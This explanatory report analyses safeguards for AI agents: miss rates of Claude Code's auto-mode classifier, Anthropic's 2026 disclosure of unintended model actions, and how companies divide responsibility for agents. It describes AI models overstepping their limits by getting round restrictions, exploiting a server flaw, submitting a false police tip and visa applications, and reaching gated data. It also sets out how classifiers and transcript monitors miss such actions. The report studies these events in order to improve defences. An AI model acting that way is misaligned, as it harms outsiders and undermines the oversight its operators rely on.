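| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 actions on forbidden targets, including file edits | 81% |
| Anthropic and Trajectory Labs, July | 720 injection attempts per model | 0% |
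| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, after improvements | Invented attacks in real sessions | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 actions on forbidden targets | 54% |

The injection figure measures the agent and the safeguards together, while the others measure whether auto mode allowed a given action.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs with nearly identical names. They don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains fewer such cases. The August study is at the other extreme, with clearly dangerous commands. An administrator who often gives vague instructions on shared systems should expect a miss rate well above 11%, though nobody has measured how much higher.

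The tests also define danger differently. In Anthropic's March collection, an employee had usually objected to the action, so the label reflects what a real person wanted. In the independent tests, an action counts as dangerous if it is on the researchers' lists. Ji and colleagues describe their lists as a mechanical application of each request's limits, but the November analysis casts doubt on this, because most of the forbidden actions there broke unstated rules. It would therefore be unfair to blame the classifier alone for these misses, but they still represent a real risk, because real users often leave out such rules and lose their colleagues' files as a result.

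File edits explain the gap between 81% and 70% in the April test. Auto mode still exempts ordinary edits in the working directory. This is reasonable for source code, because a developer can undo the edits, but less so for project files that control a running system, where the damage may occur before anyone looks at the change.

Since the spring, Anthropic has also changed the classifier, which now runs on Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, has more detailed rules, and receives information about unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The 54% from November is best compared with the 70% from April, since both cover only actions that the classifier reviewed. But when Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier missed ten (42%) in one run and 16 (67%) in another. The sample is too small to show whether the classifier has improved on ambiguous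 tasks.

The agent seems to have improved more clearly. On the same 128 tasks, 91 forbidden actions reached the classifier in April and 24 in November, when the agent used the newer model Sonnet 5.5. The two groups of researchers counted actions somewhat differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. If the improvement is real, users face less risk even if the miss rate hasn't changed, because the agent attempts fewer dangerous actions.

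### Objections to Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work longer without interruption. The company ran or commissioned the study with testers, the analysis of flagged sessions and both tests with attacks. It chose what to measure, and outsiders can't repeat the August study because Anthropic hasn't published the dangerous commands. If the classifier's rules already listed commands of that kind, the 89% would be too favourable.

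However, some of what Anthropic published counts against its own product, including the 17% miss rate and the finding that the second stage lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier did worse in independent tests, but neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how people would have judged the same actions, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval. A person clicking through prompts might do just as badly on ambiguous tasks, or much better because they know which jobs are their own.

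A more serious objection is that the testers weren't protecting their own systems. They lost nothing if they approved a command that deleted a database, and paid testers may also want to finish quickly. Developers working on their own company's systems have more to lose and know them better, so they would probably reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they would have to reject about six and a half times as many to match the classifier, which seems unlikely for someone answering their hundredth prompt of the day. The figures for flagged sessions, which come from real projects, don't suggest that manual approval works much better there.

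The objection is much stronger for careful reviewers. An experienced engineer who reviews three production changes a day, with time to look up each affected system, is doing a different job from the testers, so the study doesn't show how many dangerous changes that engineer would miss. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it called auto mode an improvement over no checks but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

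### Where human review is still worth the time

In the post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This fits the evidence on fatigue, because a person is much more likely to read the prompts if the classifier handles routine commands and only a few prompts appear each day, all about live systems.

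A company can set rules that apply before the classifier. An "ask" rule requires the user's approval for a chosen kind of command, and a "deny" rule blocks it. Administrators can set deny rules for the whole organisation that individual developers can't override. The classifier also blocks production deployments and database migrations by default, though a user can clear the block by explicitly requesting the action.

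An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is less reliable than a deny rule. The classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block, but Anthropic warns that it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. ComplexDiscovery gave the same explanation for the emails deleted from Summer Yue's inbox. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

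People can also help more by stating limits at the start than by approving commands one at a time. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, specifying the environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the researchers reran the complete tasks with these sentences, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

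The researchers wrote these sentences from the correct answers, so the limits were complete and accurate. Real users will forget some limits or get them wrong, so the benefit will be smaller. But the sentence takes a few seconds to write and gives the classifier information that only the user has.

A stronger model in the classifier would not replace that information. Yang and colleagues also sent the original requests to stronger models from the same companies, and misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

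Some commands have dangerous effects that are not apparent from either the user's request or the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote source code, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. A person reviewing the same text would have had no better chance of noticing. The researchers then ran each command in a sandbox first and gave an automated approver a short report of what had changed. With the report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. Across a larger set of tests, the reports raised the cost of approval from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

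## Anthropic, July to October 2026: unintended actions on real websites, found late

The automated checks in Claude Code work before a command runs. When they miss a dangerous command, the next safeguard is detection, where someone finds the action in the records and limits the damage, but this can be slow. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them 81 days later.

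The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, which seems right for the cases it found. But the tip did no known harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records, and Anthropic had no part in that.

### What the models were doing and which limits applied

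The cases come from Anthropic's internal use of Claude and from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In some evaluations, Anthropic deliberately gave Claude live internet access to grade it on real-world tasks.

Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

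Some of the limits were technical, such as those in the fetching tool, while others depended on the model's cooperation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. If only an instruction prohibited submission, that limit was no stronger than the project rules at PocketOS.

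Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. The "4" in that headline is the number of categories. Counting incidents would also require defining "incident", because one faulty task can produce many actions. The US State Department alone received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, which could count as one incident or twenty.

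The closest available figure for how often unintended actions occur comes from a different test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access but without the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate could be much lower for a different model doing ordinary web tasks.

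### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

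| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic starts a review of transcripts, beginning with cybersecurity evaluations |
| 18 July | Haiku 4.5 submits the tip |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents that it later discloses to the White House |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, who find the tip in the website's records |
| 9 October | The police issue a press release, and Anthropic publishes its report |

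*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News) gives the date of notification. The late September date comes from a White House statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). If the tip was among the incidents discovered then, detection took about ten weeks and notification another one or two.

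"Persistence" doesn't describe this case very well. No published account mentions a restriction that Haiku 4.5 had to get around, and a site for anonymous tips has to accept submissions from strangers. The main problem was the task, because an agent that has to invent and carry out a task for a tip form will naturally send a tip. Whoever designed the task could have prevented this by excluding police and government sites or by blocking all form submissions.

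### Why a logged action can go unnoticed

A transcript of an agent's session normally includes its instructions, the text it produced, its tool calls and their results. A network log has less detail, listing which addresses a program contacted and when. The website that receives a form keeps its own record. The false tip was therefore in the police website's records from the start, and presumably in Anthropic's transcripts too.

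The tip would not have set off an ordinary alarm, because the form accepted the text without an error message and the model was allowed to use the internet. The tip was marked as spam, which kept it away from police investigators but also removed the most likely way for anyone there to notice it.

The order of Anthropic's review probably added to the delay. According to Rijo, Anthropic first examined cybersecurity evaluations, in which internet access should have been off. It then widened the review to other runs that could have reached the internet, where it looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already disclosed and turned to milder ones only after finding none. This order is sensible for limiting serious harm, but it leaves milder incidents, such as a false tip, until last.

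The earlier incidents show how much a search can miss. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed:

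1. Software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
2. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
3. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity.

At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 90 years of full-time work to read all 9.2 million, so the reading has to be automated. An automated reader will miss some cases. It found four known cases again, which is encouraging, but four are too few to estimate how often it misses one. A reader instructed to look for break-ins could also pass over a false tip while following its instructions correctly.

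Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers read 1% of all transcripts, they have a 99% chance of missing an action that happened once. Even a fault that appears in one new transcript every day has a 44% chance (0.99⁸¹) of going unnoticed for 81 days.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check that Anthropic had also introduced by the end of August. A classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. But Haiku 4.5 presumably had internet access by design and didn't need to escape, so the classifier might well have let the tip through even if it had been running in July.

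All of these searches depend on records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both a safety filter and its logging for traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. This is worse than a slow review, after which reviewers can still find the action, because the missing logs leave them much less to search.

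### How delay adds to the harm

If a fault repeats daily and does the same damage each time, the total is:

total harm = harm per day × (days until detection + days until repair)

Suppose an agent sends the police one false tip a day, and each takes a detective two hours to rule out. If someone notices and stops the agent after one day, the police lose two hours. If that takes 81 days, they lose 162 hours, or about a month of one detective's work.

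The harm grows faster if earlier errors keep causing trouble. Suppose instead that each false tip stays in the case files and takes five minutes of investigators' time a day until someone removes it. The files hold one false tip on the first day, two on the second, and so on, which adds up to D(D + 1)/2 tip-days after D days. That is 28 tip-days after a week, or a little over two hours of work, and 3,321 after 81 days, or about 277 hours. A delay about 12 times as long therefore does about 119 times as much harm.

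No one has reported a repeat of the Philadelphia tip, but a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. If the same kind of task produced all 20, someone who noticed the first by July could have prevented the other 19.

### Switching off internet access

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably detect this behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to make the behaviour less likely.

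A filter has to recognise each dangerous action, so some get through. Without a connection, a model can't submit a form to a real website, so nobody has to guess its intent. In the earlier formula for residual risk, removing the connection brings the number of calls to real websites close to zero, whereas a better filter only lowers the miss rate.

Removing internet access still leaves a residual risk of misconfiguration, as with the role at AWS. In the four earlier cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

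It also makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic can let Claude work on saved copies of websites, where a false tip would reach only the evaluators. But a copy may lack the logins, error messages and fees that led Claude to look for workarounds. Customers will still use Claude on the live web, and they could now encounter a fault that appears only there before Anthropic finds it.

Models may also behave differently when they think their actions have no real effects. Defense One (2026) reports that in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models stopped when they could tell they were affecting real systems. Anthropic thought telling Claude it had internet access might have changed how it behaved. Evaluators who work offline may therefore see reckless behaviour that a model would avoid on a real website. Conversely, a model that recognises a test may take more care than usual.

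Anthropic could preserve more realism with a partial restriction that lets Claude read live pages but blocks it from submitting anything. This would probably have prevented the false tip and the visa applications. It might not have stopped Claude from reaching data that a website charges for, since some of that data can be retrieved with only a read request.

The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's suspension is meant to be temporary, so the company will eventually depend on its filter again. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the October report. The tools needed to pass this test, but it was an easy one if the developers already knew those cases, and it doesn't show how often the tools would miss new ones.

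### Whether the impact was minimal

The known outcomes support Anthropic's description. The police confirmed that nobody had forwarded the tip to them, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications and found no compromise of its systems. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That rating is fair, because in one of the earlier incidents 15 outside systems downloaded a harmful software package.

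But "minimal" describes only the outcomes of the cases found so far, and Anthropic is still scanning a much larger pool of transcripts. Outcomes are also a poor measure of the risk. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have taken up hours of work or raised a family's hopes, and for 81 days nobody would have known to withdraw it.

The police complained that Anthropic hadn't told them about the tip for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Their complaint holds even though the tip did no known harm, because they could not check its effects until they knew about it. Anthropic itself gave the complaint support after the July incidents, when it conceded that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs "more thoroughly".

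The complaint is weaker for the last part of the delay, because one or two weeks between discovery and notification is not very long when Anthropic had to confirm several cases and identify the agencies involved. It could still have sent the police a short warning sooner, since the website, the date and the text of the tip were enough for them to find the tip. The White House now expects AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately", though its statement didn't specify any penalties. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the wait by two weeks at most. To shorten the other ten weeks, Anthropic would have had to search its transcripts for minor incidents earlier.

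## How product, security and IT teams divide the responsibility

The people who design an assistant's task can prevent it from sending a false tip to the police, and those who search its transcripts can find one that was sent. In most companies these two groups work in different teams, and a third team manages the assistant's accounts and tokens.

Several organisations published ways to divide these duties in 2025 and 2026. Most describe in detail what a company and its vendors each have to do, but cover the teams inside the company much less. Accepting the remaining risk is the duty they most often leave without a named owner.

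### The usual division and the people it leaves out

The product team usually decides what the assistant may do. It picks the tools, writes or edits their descriptions, and chooses which calls need a person's approval. The security team sets policy for all assistants, tests and monitors them, and leads incident response. The IT team manages accounts, roles, tokens, settings and the connectors that link the assistant to other systems, such as mail or payments.

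A single safeguard often needs all three teams. For a permission prompt, the product team writes the text, IT configures which calls trigger it, and security tests whether people read it. If a deletion goes through without a prompt, each team can blame another. Companies therefore often distinguish between responsibility, which means doing the work, and accountability, which means answering for the result. Only one team should be accountable for a task, even when several share the work.

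This three-way division leaves out four parties. Data owners are the managers who decide who may use a dataset and keep it accurate. The vendor controls code that customers can't inspect. The user knows what the request meant. An executive has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, because product managers and security engineers can measure or reduce a risk but usually have no authority to accept losses for the company.

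### What vendors and customers each have to do

Microsoft adapted its model of responsibility for AI security from cloud computing, where providers and customers had already divided security duties. The model has three layers. According to Microsoft's 2026 slides, the usage layer covers user training, identity and access, and data governance. The application layer covers plugins, design and safety systems, and the platform layer covers the AI model.

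The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including "plugin governance". With Azure AI, customers build their own applications and share responsibility for design and integration with Microsoft. Customers are always responsible for training their users. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave the customer with the fewest duties.

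The Copilot fault of January 2026 involved more than one layer, because the customer writes the DLP rule, which belongs to data governance, but Microsoft's software has to apply it. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes a similar division for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies the monitoring and enforcement, while the customer configures them and is responsible for the outcomes of the agents' actions. SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but not settled. Its caution seems right, because under this division customers with correct settings would have been responsible in January for an outcome that only Microsoft could have prevented.

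Third-party tools complicate the division further. In its June 2026 guidance on agent tools, Microsoft tells customers to keep a list of approved MCP publishers and servers, switch on only the tools an agent needs, and name an owner for every third-party server before production use. This is consistent with Microsoft's responsibility for plugin governance if Microsoft governs the plugins it supplies and customers govern any they add. But a customer who has read only that Microsoft handles plugins could easily assume it checks all of them.

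The guidance also shows how an approval can be too narrow. In its invoice example, the lead of the team that owned the service reviewed and approved the bank-details tool without a separate security review. The tool had an owner, but nobody was responsible for checking it again when its description changed.

### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, goes further than Microsoft's model in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The framework has five layers and a principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

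CoSAI illustrates the division of responsibility with a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data. The model's provider is accountable for how easily the model follows injected text, and the cloud provider for isolating customers from each other. The application's developer is accountable for the filters and data access controls, and the company that deploys the chatbot for classifying the data and preparing for incidents. This division lets each party fix its own part without first agreeing on who was most at fault.

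However, CoSAI doesn't follow its principle consistently. It ranks agents by autonomy from L0, which only gives information, to L5, which makes decisions across several domains. At the two highest levels, the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. A person is least likely to notice a mistake at these levels, so a single accountable party is most needed there. CoSAI's summary matrix also marks the application layer on rented infrastructure as both "Customer-owned" and "Provider-managed".

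CoSAI's detailed matrices have a single column for "End User/Organization", which covers the employee who types a request, the IT administrator and the chief executive. A company that copies the matrices therefore still has to divide most of its own duties.

CoSAI also claims that the existing three-layer models don't address training data governance, but Microsoft's slides list it in the platform layer. CoSAI is more convincing when it criticises those models for leaving out the boundaries of agents and the use of unapproved assistants.

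The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on an earlier framework that divides 247 control objectives among five supply chain roles. It adds an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. This conflicts with CoSAI's shared accountability for highly autonomous agents. A company can still combine the two by giving each component an owner and naming one person who answers for the whole agent. That person would be useful when every component works as designed but the combination causes harm, as in the invoice example.

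### Duties inside the company

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, does divide duties between internal teams:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the escalation process |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor agents, and educate users |
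| Cybersecurity teams | Define baseline safeguards and templates, model threats, and run regular attack tests |
| Users | Follow policies, attend training and report problems |

IMDA presents this table as an illustration, since companies organise themselves differently. The table has no row for IT or data owners. Elsewhere, IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and that users not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The table doesn't show who should create these identities and enforce these limits.

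IMDA also makes product teams responsible for testing before launch and monitoring afterwards, which many companies expect security teams to do. Product teams know what the assistant should do, but they have a reason to pass their own work. Security teams are more independent but may not recognise when the assistant has issued a wrong refund. It makes sense for the product team to test ordinary requests and for security to test attacks, as long as one of them is accountable for deciding whether the tests are sufficient.

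### The risk register

A risk register is a list of the ways a system could cause harm, usually with the planned safeguards. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) includes one for agents as part of its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency.

The framework starts from what an agent can do, such as executing code or making payments, because many tools can give an agent the same capability. A risk belongs in the register if it arises from a part of the system, follows from a recognised kind of failure, and leads to a safety or security harm. Developers declare their agent's capabilities on a form, and a central governance team checks the declarations.

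The company then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for each. Risks that reach both minimums need specific controls. In Khoo and colleagues' example of an invented research assistant, 10 of 38 applicable risks remain after this step, and the register links them to 17 controls. For a coding agent with more capabilities, at a company with a lower minimum for likelihood, 25 of 48 risks remain.

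This method makes the work manageable, but it can remove rare disasters. Suppose a shop wants an assistant that issues refunds, and requires at least 3 for both ratings. Four risks from the register might then look like this, with invented ratings and an added column for owners:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Needs specific controls | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised business transactions | 3 | 4 | Yes | Product |
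| Overly permissive roles | 4 | 3 | Yes | IT |
| Poisoned tool | 4 | 2 | No | Security |
| Leaked transaction credentials | 5 | 2 | No | IT |

The most damaging risk is excluded because it is unlikely. A company can prevent this by requiring controls for every risk with an impact of 5, however rare.

The published register has no column for owners. It could therefore list the right controls for a leaked credential while IT and the product team each assume that the other has put them in place. CoSAI asks for a register with owners and deadlines, so the two documents work better together. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework in practice.

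### Where the frameworks conflict

The frameworks hold a company accountable for the agents it deploys. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer 812.02 dollars after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

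Government and industry guidance differs more on what agents should be allowed to do than on how teams should divide responsibility for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. IMDA accepts agents that make payments, provided that a person approves significant steps, and CoSAI assigns duties even for fully autonomous agents. A company that strictly follows the Australian advice wouldn't build a refund assistant, so it would have little need to divide duties for one.

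Recommendations differ on who should manage the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to handle AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, while Khoo and colleagues propose a separate register and a central team for AI. A separate register may help with new risks such as misleading tool descriptions. But IT already reviews roles and tokens for ordinary software, and a second process for the same accounts could leave each team relying on the other's review.

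### A refund assistant from request to launch

Suppose an online shop receives 1,500 simple refund requests a month, averaging 30 euros each. The head of customer support asks for an assistant that reads tickets and issues these refunds.

The product manager writes down what the assistant may do: read tickets, look up orders, refund up to 50 euros to the original payment method, and send a reply. Larger refunds need a support employee's approval. In CoSAI's terms, small refunds are L3 and larger ones are L2, and at both levels the application's developer, here the shop's own product team, is accountable for the agent's behaviour.

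The data owners then decide what the assistant may read. The finance manager allows order totals but not card numbers, and the support manager confirms that the refund policy page is current. If the page still promises refunds within 60 days after the shop has shortened the period to 30, the assistant will approve refunds it should refuse, even though every technical safeguard works.

IT creates a separate account for the assistant. The account can read tickets and orders and issue refunds, but can't change prices or customers' payment details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that added an outside supplier's scheduling component to its support-ticket agent. An attacker who took over the component could reach the billing and refund agents, because the company had not separated them properly. The shop should therefore not give its scheduling tool access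 to the refund account.

The payment system has to enforce the 50-euro limit, because the model may not follow a limit that appears only in the tool's description. Security's first test shows that a customer who wants 200 euros back can write four tickets and get four 50-euro refunds from the assistant for the same order, each within the limit. IT therefore adds a limit per order and a cap of 2,000 euros a day on all refunds the assistant issues without a person's approval.

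The shop could divide the tasks like this:

| Task | Accountable owner | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Product manager | Security can refuse a tool |
| Tool descriptions | Product manager | Security checks them against the code where it is available |
| Role and token scope | IT manager | Product lists the operations the assistant needs |
| Data labels | Data owner for each set of data | IT applies the labels, and security tests the rules that use them |
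| Approval limits | Product manager | Finance agrees to the amounts, and IT enforces them |
| Testing | Security manager | Product supplies ordinary cases and fixes faults |
| Logs | Security manager | IT stores them where the assistant can't change them |
| Shutdown | IT manager | Support supervisors and security can stop the assistant without asking |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | Executive responsible for customer support | Security writes the estimate |

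Different companies could reasonably choose different owners. It matters more that each row has only one owner, with the authority and time to do the work.

CoSAI recommends logging each tool call with its inputs, the agent's identity, every human override and every attempt to cross a boundary. A record that only reads "refund issued" would not show which ticket led to the refund. The shop also has to decide how long to keep the logs, because they contain customers' complaints and addresses.

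The shutdown needs particular care because the owner may be asleep when the assistant goes wrong. CoSAI's example plan assigns an immediate halt to an incident commander, with a response time of about ten seconds. A person who first has to read an alert and log in can't act that quickly, so software has to stop the assistant when it reaches a limit. The supervisor on shift needs a switch for problems that the software doesn't detect. According to advice published by New Business, companies should decide who can stop an agent before they connect it to real systems, and these people need an incentive to intervene. If the shop criticises a supervisor for every false alarm, the supervisor will wait too long to use the switch.

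### What happens when a tool changes after approval

Three months after launch, the supplier of the refund tool adds an optional input called `destination`. In the new description, the supplier tells the model to use this input when a customer wants the money sent to a different account.

Without a check for changes, the assistant's program receives the new tool definition the next time it requests the list of tools. A fraudster with access to a customer's mailbox then writes that the old card has expired and gives a new account number. The assistant refunds 45 euros to that number. The order is real, the amount is under the limit, and the assistant's own account has permission to issue refunds.

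The shop can detect the change by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that software calculates from a text and that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the text. The process would then be:

1. IT's software compares the fingerprint of the new definition with the approved one and blocks the tool when they differ.
2. The product manager reads the change and decides whether the assistant needs it. Here it doesn't, so IT removes the new input from the definition that the model receives and rejects any call that includes it.
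3. Security repeats the tests that involve refunds.
4. The executive reviews the change only if it could increase the losses that they accepted.

Until the review is finished, employees issue the refunds themselves. At four minutes each, 50 refunds take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. This extra work gives the product manager a reason to hurry the review, so someone else should decide when to lift the block. In this example, the security manager decides, and is also accountable for the tests.

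A fingerprint detects changes to the description but not to the code behind it. IMDA recommends settling a supplier's security obligations in the contract, and the shop could use the contract to require notice before the supplier changes the description or the code. The shop would be better protected if its own payment system allowed refunds only to the original payment method. That rule would have stopped the fraud even if nobody had noticed the new input.

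Someone also has to be responsible for retiring the assistant, but IMDA's lists of duties don't mention this. When the shop replaces the assistant, IT has to revoke its token, delete its account and remove its connectors. Security keeps the logs for as long as the retention rules require, and support takes over any open tickets. If an unrevoked token remains in an old settings file, another agent may find and use it years later, just as the agent at PocketOS found and used a token meant for a different task.

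### Who accepts the remaining risk

Both IMDA and Khoo and colleagues ask organisations to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, but neither specifies who should make that decision. If no particular person accepts the risk, the organisation accepts it by default when it launches the assistant.

To decide, the executive needs estimates of the expected and worst-case losses. Suppose the shop would want to refuse 2% of the 1,500 monthly refund requests, or 30 a month, and the safeguards miss 40% of these. The assistant then issues 12 wrong refunds a month, which cost 360 euros at the average refund value. In the worst case, a fault begins on Friday morning and nobody notices until Monday, so the daily cap allows 6,000 euros of wrong refunds over the three days.

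The executive can compare the 360 euros with the wages the assistant saves. The worst case of 6,000 euros depends on the cap and on how quickly someone notices. If the executive finds it too high, the shop can lower the cap or have someone check the refunds on Saturdays.

The executive whose budget pays for the losses is best placed to accept the risk, since that person also gets the benefit. The product manager may be too eager to launch, and the security manager may be too reluctant, because security gets the blame for an incident but little credit for faster refunds. Security should still write the risk estimate, so that the person who wants the assistant doesn't also decide how dangerous it is.

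A risk acceptance should expire on a set date, such as six months after launch, or earlier if the assistant's tools, limits or model change. Otherwise, the assistant in use may differ from the one whose risk an executive accepted.

An executive can't accept every risk on other people's behalf. If the assistant sends one customer's address to another, the first customer bears much of the harm and never agreed to the risk. The Philadelphia police likewise had no say in Anthropic's evaluations. When outsiders could be harmed, the shop has to ask whether the risk is lawful and fair to them, which it can't determine by comparing the risk with its own savings.

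### Which team could have acted in each incident

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 test whether this division would have worked:

| Incident | Who could have prevented it | Who could have noticed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | IT, with a narrower role for the agent | IT, by comparing the engineer's role with the permissions the job needed |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The vendor Railway, with a token limited to domains | IT, by searching project files for live tokens |
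| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026 | The vendor Microsoft, by testing the rule in every folder | Customers' security teams, with planted messages |
| Amazon, March 2026 | The data owner, by updating the wiki page | A second engineer reviewing the change |
| Meta, March 2026 | The product team, by making the agent wait for approval before it posted | Security, with an alert when access to data widened |
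| Anthropic, July 2026 | The team that designed the task, by excluding police websites | Security, with an earlier search for submitted forms |

In three of the six incidents, a vendor or a data owner was best placed to prevent the harm. If a company had assigned duties only to product, security and IT, it would have made no one responsible for the most useful measure in those cases. Its own teams could still have noticed the problem in all three.

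The table assumes separate teams. At a small company such as PocketOS, one engineer may choose the tools, create the tokens and approve the result. Naming that engineer in every row wouldn't provide an independent check. A small company can compensate with software-enforced limits, or pay an outsider to review the few tokens and tools that could destroy the business.

### Central control or ownership by product teams

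Companies disagree about whether security should approve every assistant and tool, or whether product teams should decide for themselves within general rules.

Supporters of central control can point to the invoice example, in which the team that wanted the tool also approved it. A product team has a deadline and usually benefits from approving a tool. It also sees only its own assistant. If four assistants use the same payment account, each may look harmless on its own, and only a team with an overview can notice that one leaked token would expose all four. Supporters can also cite Khoo and colleagues, who warn that threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system, is very complex for developers without security training. The central team they describe gives a company a single view of the risks it has taken and the controls it uses.

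The best argument for product ownership is that most harmful calls are harmful because of details only the product team knows. A security engineer can verify that the refund limit works but can't judge whether 50 euros is the right amount. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one sentence about what the agent was allowed to touch prevented most of the classifier's mistakes, and the people closest to the work are the ones who can write it.

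Central approval is also slow. If a company's assistants have 40 tool changes a week and each review takes two hours, the company needs two full-time employees to do the 80 hours of reviews. With only one, the queue grows by 20 changes a week. Khoo and colleagues consider assessing every agent individually and in depth unsustainable in the long run, so they use standard forms and thresholds.

Each side is right about different tasks. Security and IT should control what software can enforce uniformly across assistants, such as token scopes, the list of approved servers and log storage. Product teams should decide what their own assistant is for and when it has to ask. Under IMDA's similar allocation, security teams write baseline safeguards and templates that technical teams adapt to each agent. Security should also have a veto over tools that move money, delete data or send it outside the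 company. If a fifth of the 40 weekly changes involve such tools, reviewing them takes 16 hours a week.

How much the security team should review depends on how many assistants the company has. With five, the team can and probably should read every change. With 500, the company has to rely on product teams for most decisions and check samples of their work. If a product team and the security team cannot agree, the executive who accepts the risk should decide and record the reason.

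### Assistants that nobody approved

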